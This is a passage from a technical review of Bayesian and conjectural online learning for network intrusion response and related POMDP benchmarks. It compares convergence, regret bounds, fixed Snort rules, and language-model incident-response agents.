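| Unknown parameter | Candidates | Truth | Posterior |
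|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the attacker looks ahead | 1, 2 | 1 | Settles on 1 after 5 steps |
| Number of clients, fixed | 9, 12 | 12 | Settles on 12 after 18 steps |
| Number of clients, changing at every step | 0 to 200 | Varies | Does not settle |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0, 0.05, …, 0.8 | 1 | Gathers on 0.8 |

The first two problems are easy because their observations are informative. If "settled" means a probability of 95 per cent, the log odds must rise by 0.59 per step to settle in 5 steps and by 0.16 per step to settle in 18. In the machine problem, a run just after a repair raises the log odds of a true θ of 0.8 against 0.5 by only 0.0025 on average, so reaching 95 per cent would take about 1,200 such runs.

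In the last row, the true value is not a candidate, and the posterior concentrates on the nearest candidate, as the concentration theorem predicts. This is slow even with good data. Starting from a uniform prior, a defender that could see that every attack succeeded would still need 47 attacks to assign 95 per cent probability to 0.8, because success is almost as likely under 0.75. The misspecification is also mild, since 0.8 and 1 both describe an attacker who usually succeeds. The backdoor that lets an intruder remain after the gateway is blocked would be a harder test, because the defender would be wrong about the effect of its own action.

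Hammar and colleagues found that convergence took longer with larger candidate sets for all three unknowns. They attribute this to the defender's greater initial uncertainty, which is part of the reason. Going from 2 to 17 equally likely candidates lowers the initial log odds of the best one by 2.8, which roughly doubles the time to reach 95 per cent probability if each observation is as informative as before. But the candidates in larger sets are also often closer together. Halving the distance between the truth and the nearest other candidate cuts the Kullback-Leibler divergence to about a quarter, so the defender needs about four times as many observations.

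When the number of clients keeps changing, the evidence becomes outdated before the posterior can settle. A client stays for four steps on average, but distinguishing 12 clients from 9 took 18 steps even when the number was fixed. By then, nearly all the original clients would have left.

The defender's cost rose with the error in its conjecture about either the attacker's lookahead or the number of clients, so learning did matter.

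Hammar and colleagues also compared their method, Conjectural Online Learning, with reinforcement learning. The defender's cost oscillated when each player repeatedly learned a best response to the other, but it was much steadier under Conjectural Online Learning. They also report faster convergence than two deep-learning methods: PPO, which trains a policy by trial and error, and neural fictitious self-play, which approximates an equilibrium. But they warn that these baselines solve different problems. Computing an equilibrium in advance is a larger task than improving a given base policy against a conjectured opponent, so faster convergence does not make their method better.

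### A comparison with fixed rules

The fifth scenario ran on the digital twin itself. Its baselines were two versions of Snort, a widely used intrusion-prevention system. One blocked traffic that caused high-priority alerts, and the other did the same for medium-priority alerts. The attacker attacked at every step and disguised its address.

In this scenario, both the clients' and the attacker's alerts change after about 50 steps. Before the change, an attack causes no alert with probability 0.4, a medium alert with probability 0.3 and a high alert with probability 0.3. Afterwards, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A medium alert is three times as likely from the attacker as from a client before the change, but three times as likely from a client as from the attacker afterwards, so no fixed rule for medium alerts can be right in both periods.

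The next table shows what the candidates' own probabilities imply for three rules, assuming that the second Snort version also blocks high-priority alerts. The last rule blocks an alert if it is more likely to come from the attacker, and its figures assume that the defender recognises the change at once.

| Rule | Attacks blocked, before / after | Client traffic blocked, before / after |
|---|---|---|
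| High alerts only | 30% / 80% | 5% / 30% |
| Medium and high alerts | 60% / 90% | 15% / 60% |
| Whichever source is more likely | 60% / 80% | 15% / 30% |

The adaptive rule blocks more attacks than the first rule before the change and less client traffic than the second rule after it, but it does not beat either rule on both measures. Hammar and colleagues report that, on the twin, their method blocked a higher percentage of attacks and a lower percentage of client traffic than Snort. The test suits a learning method because the candidate set consists of exactly the old and new alert distributions. A test on a network whose traffic changed in another way would show how well the method works when neither candidate fits.

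### The CAGE-2 benchmark

Hammar and Li tested MOBAL, their method with quantized beliefs, on CAGE-2, a public benchmark in which an agent defends a simulated company network. They report that it adapts better than earlier methods and is more robust to a wrong model.

Other results on the benchmark show how much planning with a model can contribute. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) reports average costs over 1,000 evaluations of 100 steps each. A base policy computed from state beliefs, without lookahead, had a cost of 62 after 8.5 minutes of computation. After 1,000 minutes of training, PPO had a cost of 341 using only the latest observation and 326 using a particle filter to track the state, so better tracking alone helped it little. Neither method keeps a posterior over parameters, so these figures do not measure learning about θ.

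### Bayes-adaptive planning and posterior sampling

The Tiger problem is a small, standard test for POMDP methods. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it, for a small penalty, before opening a door. Ross and colleagues used a version in which the agent did not know how reliable its hearing was. Its prior was equivalent to five correct and three wrong reports, which implies an accuracy of 62.5 per cent, while the true accuracy was 85 per cent. The prior allowed for the true value but made it unlikely, giving accuracies above 85 per cent a probability of only 7 per cent. Over 100 episodes, both the estimate and the agent's reward improved.

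Ross and colleagues planned by searching a few steps ahead. Katt and colleagues used that planner as their baseline because nobody had proposed another for Bayes-adaptive POMDPs. They report that their method, BA-POMCP, solved problems that earlier methods could not. Much of the gain is computational. In their experiments, a few transitions often occurred much more than the rest, so most counts stayed the same for a long time. They therefore let particles share one fixed table of counts and store only their own changes to it, so copying a particle takes much less computation.

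Tang and colleagues tested an approximate version of PS4POMDPs, which drew parameters by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and found sublinear regret. This is encouraging because approximate planning could have made regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. But a finite run can show only that the growth of regret is slowing, and a small constant error per episode may take many episodes to become visible.

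The approach is difficult to compare with other algorithms in experiments. Tang and colleagues consider those with similar guarantees impractical or impossible to implement. Some must optimise jointly over parameters and policies in every episode, and others require the best achievable reward under every possible parameter vector.

### Checking an error bound term by term

Tan and Xu tested the terms of their regret bound for PF-MCTQ by varying one computing budget at a time. They used a version of the Tiger problem that meets all the bound's assumptions. In this version, observations are correct with probability 0.85, the discount factor is 0.8, and the state keeps mixing whatever the agent does.

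| What increased | Error at the start and end | Measured rate | Rate in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles J, from 8 to 512 | 0.144 to 0.012 | J^(−0.59) | J^(−0.027) |
| Simulations N, from 4 to 512 | 0.171 to 0.015 | N^(−0.50) | N^(−0.50) |
| Tree depth d, from 0 to 12 | 0.314 to 0.022 | Factor 0.80 per level | Factor 0.80 per level |
| Steps T (cumulative estimation error) | | T^0.57 | T^0.75 |

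The simulation and depth terms match the theorem, and the other two errors do better than their bounds. With 64 times as many particles, the theorem's particle term falls by only about 11 per cent, but the measured error fell by 92 per cent. The experiment supports dividing the error into four sources, but not the slow rate at which the theorem's particle term shrinks.

Tan and Xu also found the smallest tested budgets that brought each computational error below a target. For a target of 0.10, they needed 16 particles, 16 simulations per action and a depth of 6. For 0.025, they needed 128 particles, 256 simulations per action and a depth of 12. These figures cannot simply be combined, because they isolated each error and the simulation error grows with depth. With the usual three actions and two observations, there are about 2.2 billion possible twelve-step histories, far too many for 256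 simulations per action to cover.

The theorem does not cover the larger experiments. These use neural networks and no tree, so they rely on a learned form of QMDP. They also fit a single model by maximum likelihood, so they provide no evidence about parameter posteriors.

- In HeartSteps, a simulated mobile-health problem, PF-MCTQ usually beat a simple baseline over five seeds. It did worse than a method designed for the problem's linear structure.
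- In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with either its positions or its velocities hidden, the agent earned high returns within a few thousand steps. When Tan and Xu extended the run to 49,200 steps, its policy collapsed.
- In a search for an item among K boxes, a filter with J particles has a chance of (1 − 1/K)^J of starting without the true location. For 100 boxes and 100 particles this is 37 per cent.

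Tan and Xu repaired the Ant agent by resuming updates to its model, restoring a standard penalty on large network weights and, most importantly, updating the policy less often. Near the end of the run, the repaired agent averaged returns of 893 with positions hidden and 822 with velocities hidden, compared with −396 and −518 before the repair. The results after the repair come from three seeds and the earlier ones from two. The original run had stopped at 3,000 steps, too early to show the collapse.

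### The price of assuming one cause

In *Gather or Act?*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) measured the losses certainty equivalence can cause in a simulated chemical plant. In the main example, a group of sensor readings stops changing. Either a network link has failed or the module that converts the readings has frozen, and the plant behaves identically in both cases. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour, while the plant may be drifting towards a shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would identify the cause.

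The dataset contains 9,908 decisions from 1,990 simulated faults and disturbances. For each ambiguous decision, Mohammadi Ruzbahani simulated every available action under both possible causes and weighted the losses by the exact posterior. Gathering evidence was the best choice in 15.5 per cent of ambiguous decisions in the ordinary set. In a set with more high-stakes cases, it was best in 33.1 per cent of the ambiguous decisions without a backup channel. Acting as if the cause were known was wrong in 29 per cent of ambiguous decisions in the ordinary set and 34 per cent in the high-stakes set.

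Mohammadi Ruzbahani then trained decision rules on these costs. In the high-stakes set, a rule trained on posterior-weighted costs had 11 per cent lower regret than the same rule trained on costs computed with the true cause known. For ambiguous decisions without a backup channel, the reduction was 27 per cent. In the ordinary set, the reduction was small and could have been due to chance.

The advantage in the high-stakes set remained when the posterior had moderate errors. Training on the costs under a single assumed cause gave worse results than training with the true cause known. This supports planning with the whole posterior even when its probabilities are only roughly right. However, there are again few candidates. The posterior covers two causes, and the simulator supplies a correct model of the evidence for each.

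### Language models that revise their conjectures

Some recent agents form conjectures without relying on a fixed set of candidates. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), a language model trained on past incidents reads the system logs and conjectures what attack is under way. It proposes several responses, simulates their consequences under that conjecture and chooses one. If the alerts that follow differ from the simulated ones, it revises the conjecture. On incident logs from the literature, the agent recovered the network up to 23 per cent faster than frontier language models did.

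This revision is not Bayesian, though it resembles Bayesian learning in that the agent replaces a conjecture that predicts badly. The agent does not put a prior over a set of attacks or weight each attack by the probability of the observed alerts. A single unusual alert may lead it to drop a correct conjecture that a Bayesian agent would have kept, and the concentration theorem does not apply to this revision.

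*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, one of two related papers from August 2026, adds a check on the conjecture by testing the inferred attack in a digital twin. Its defender keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state of the network but plans with the transition model that follows from one inferred attack, which is certainty equivalence again. The other paper, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, also treats incident response as a POMDP and penalizes each action by the time it takes.

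Such agents do have one advantage over a Bayesian learner with a fixed candidate set, because the language model can propose a cause outside that set, such as the backdoor, after a response fails. A designer could then add this cause to the set and run repeated simulations to estimate the probability of the observed alerts under each candidate, which is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule.
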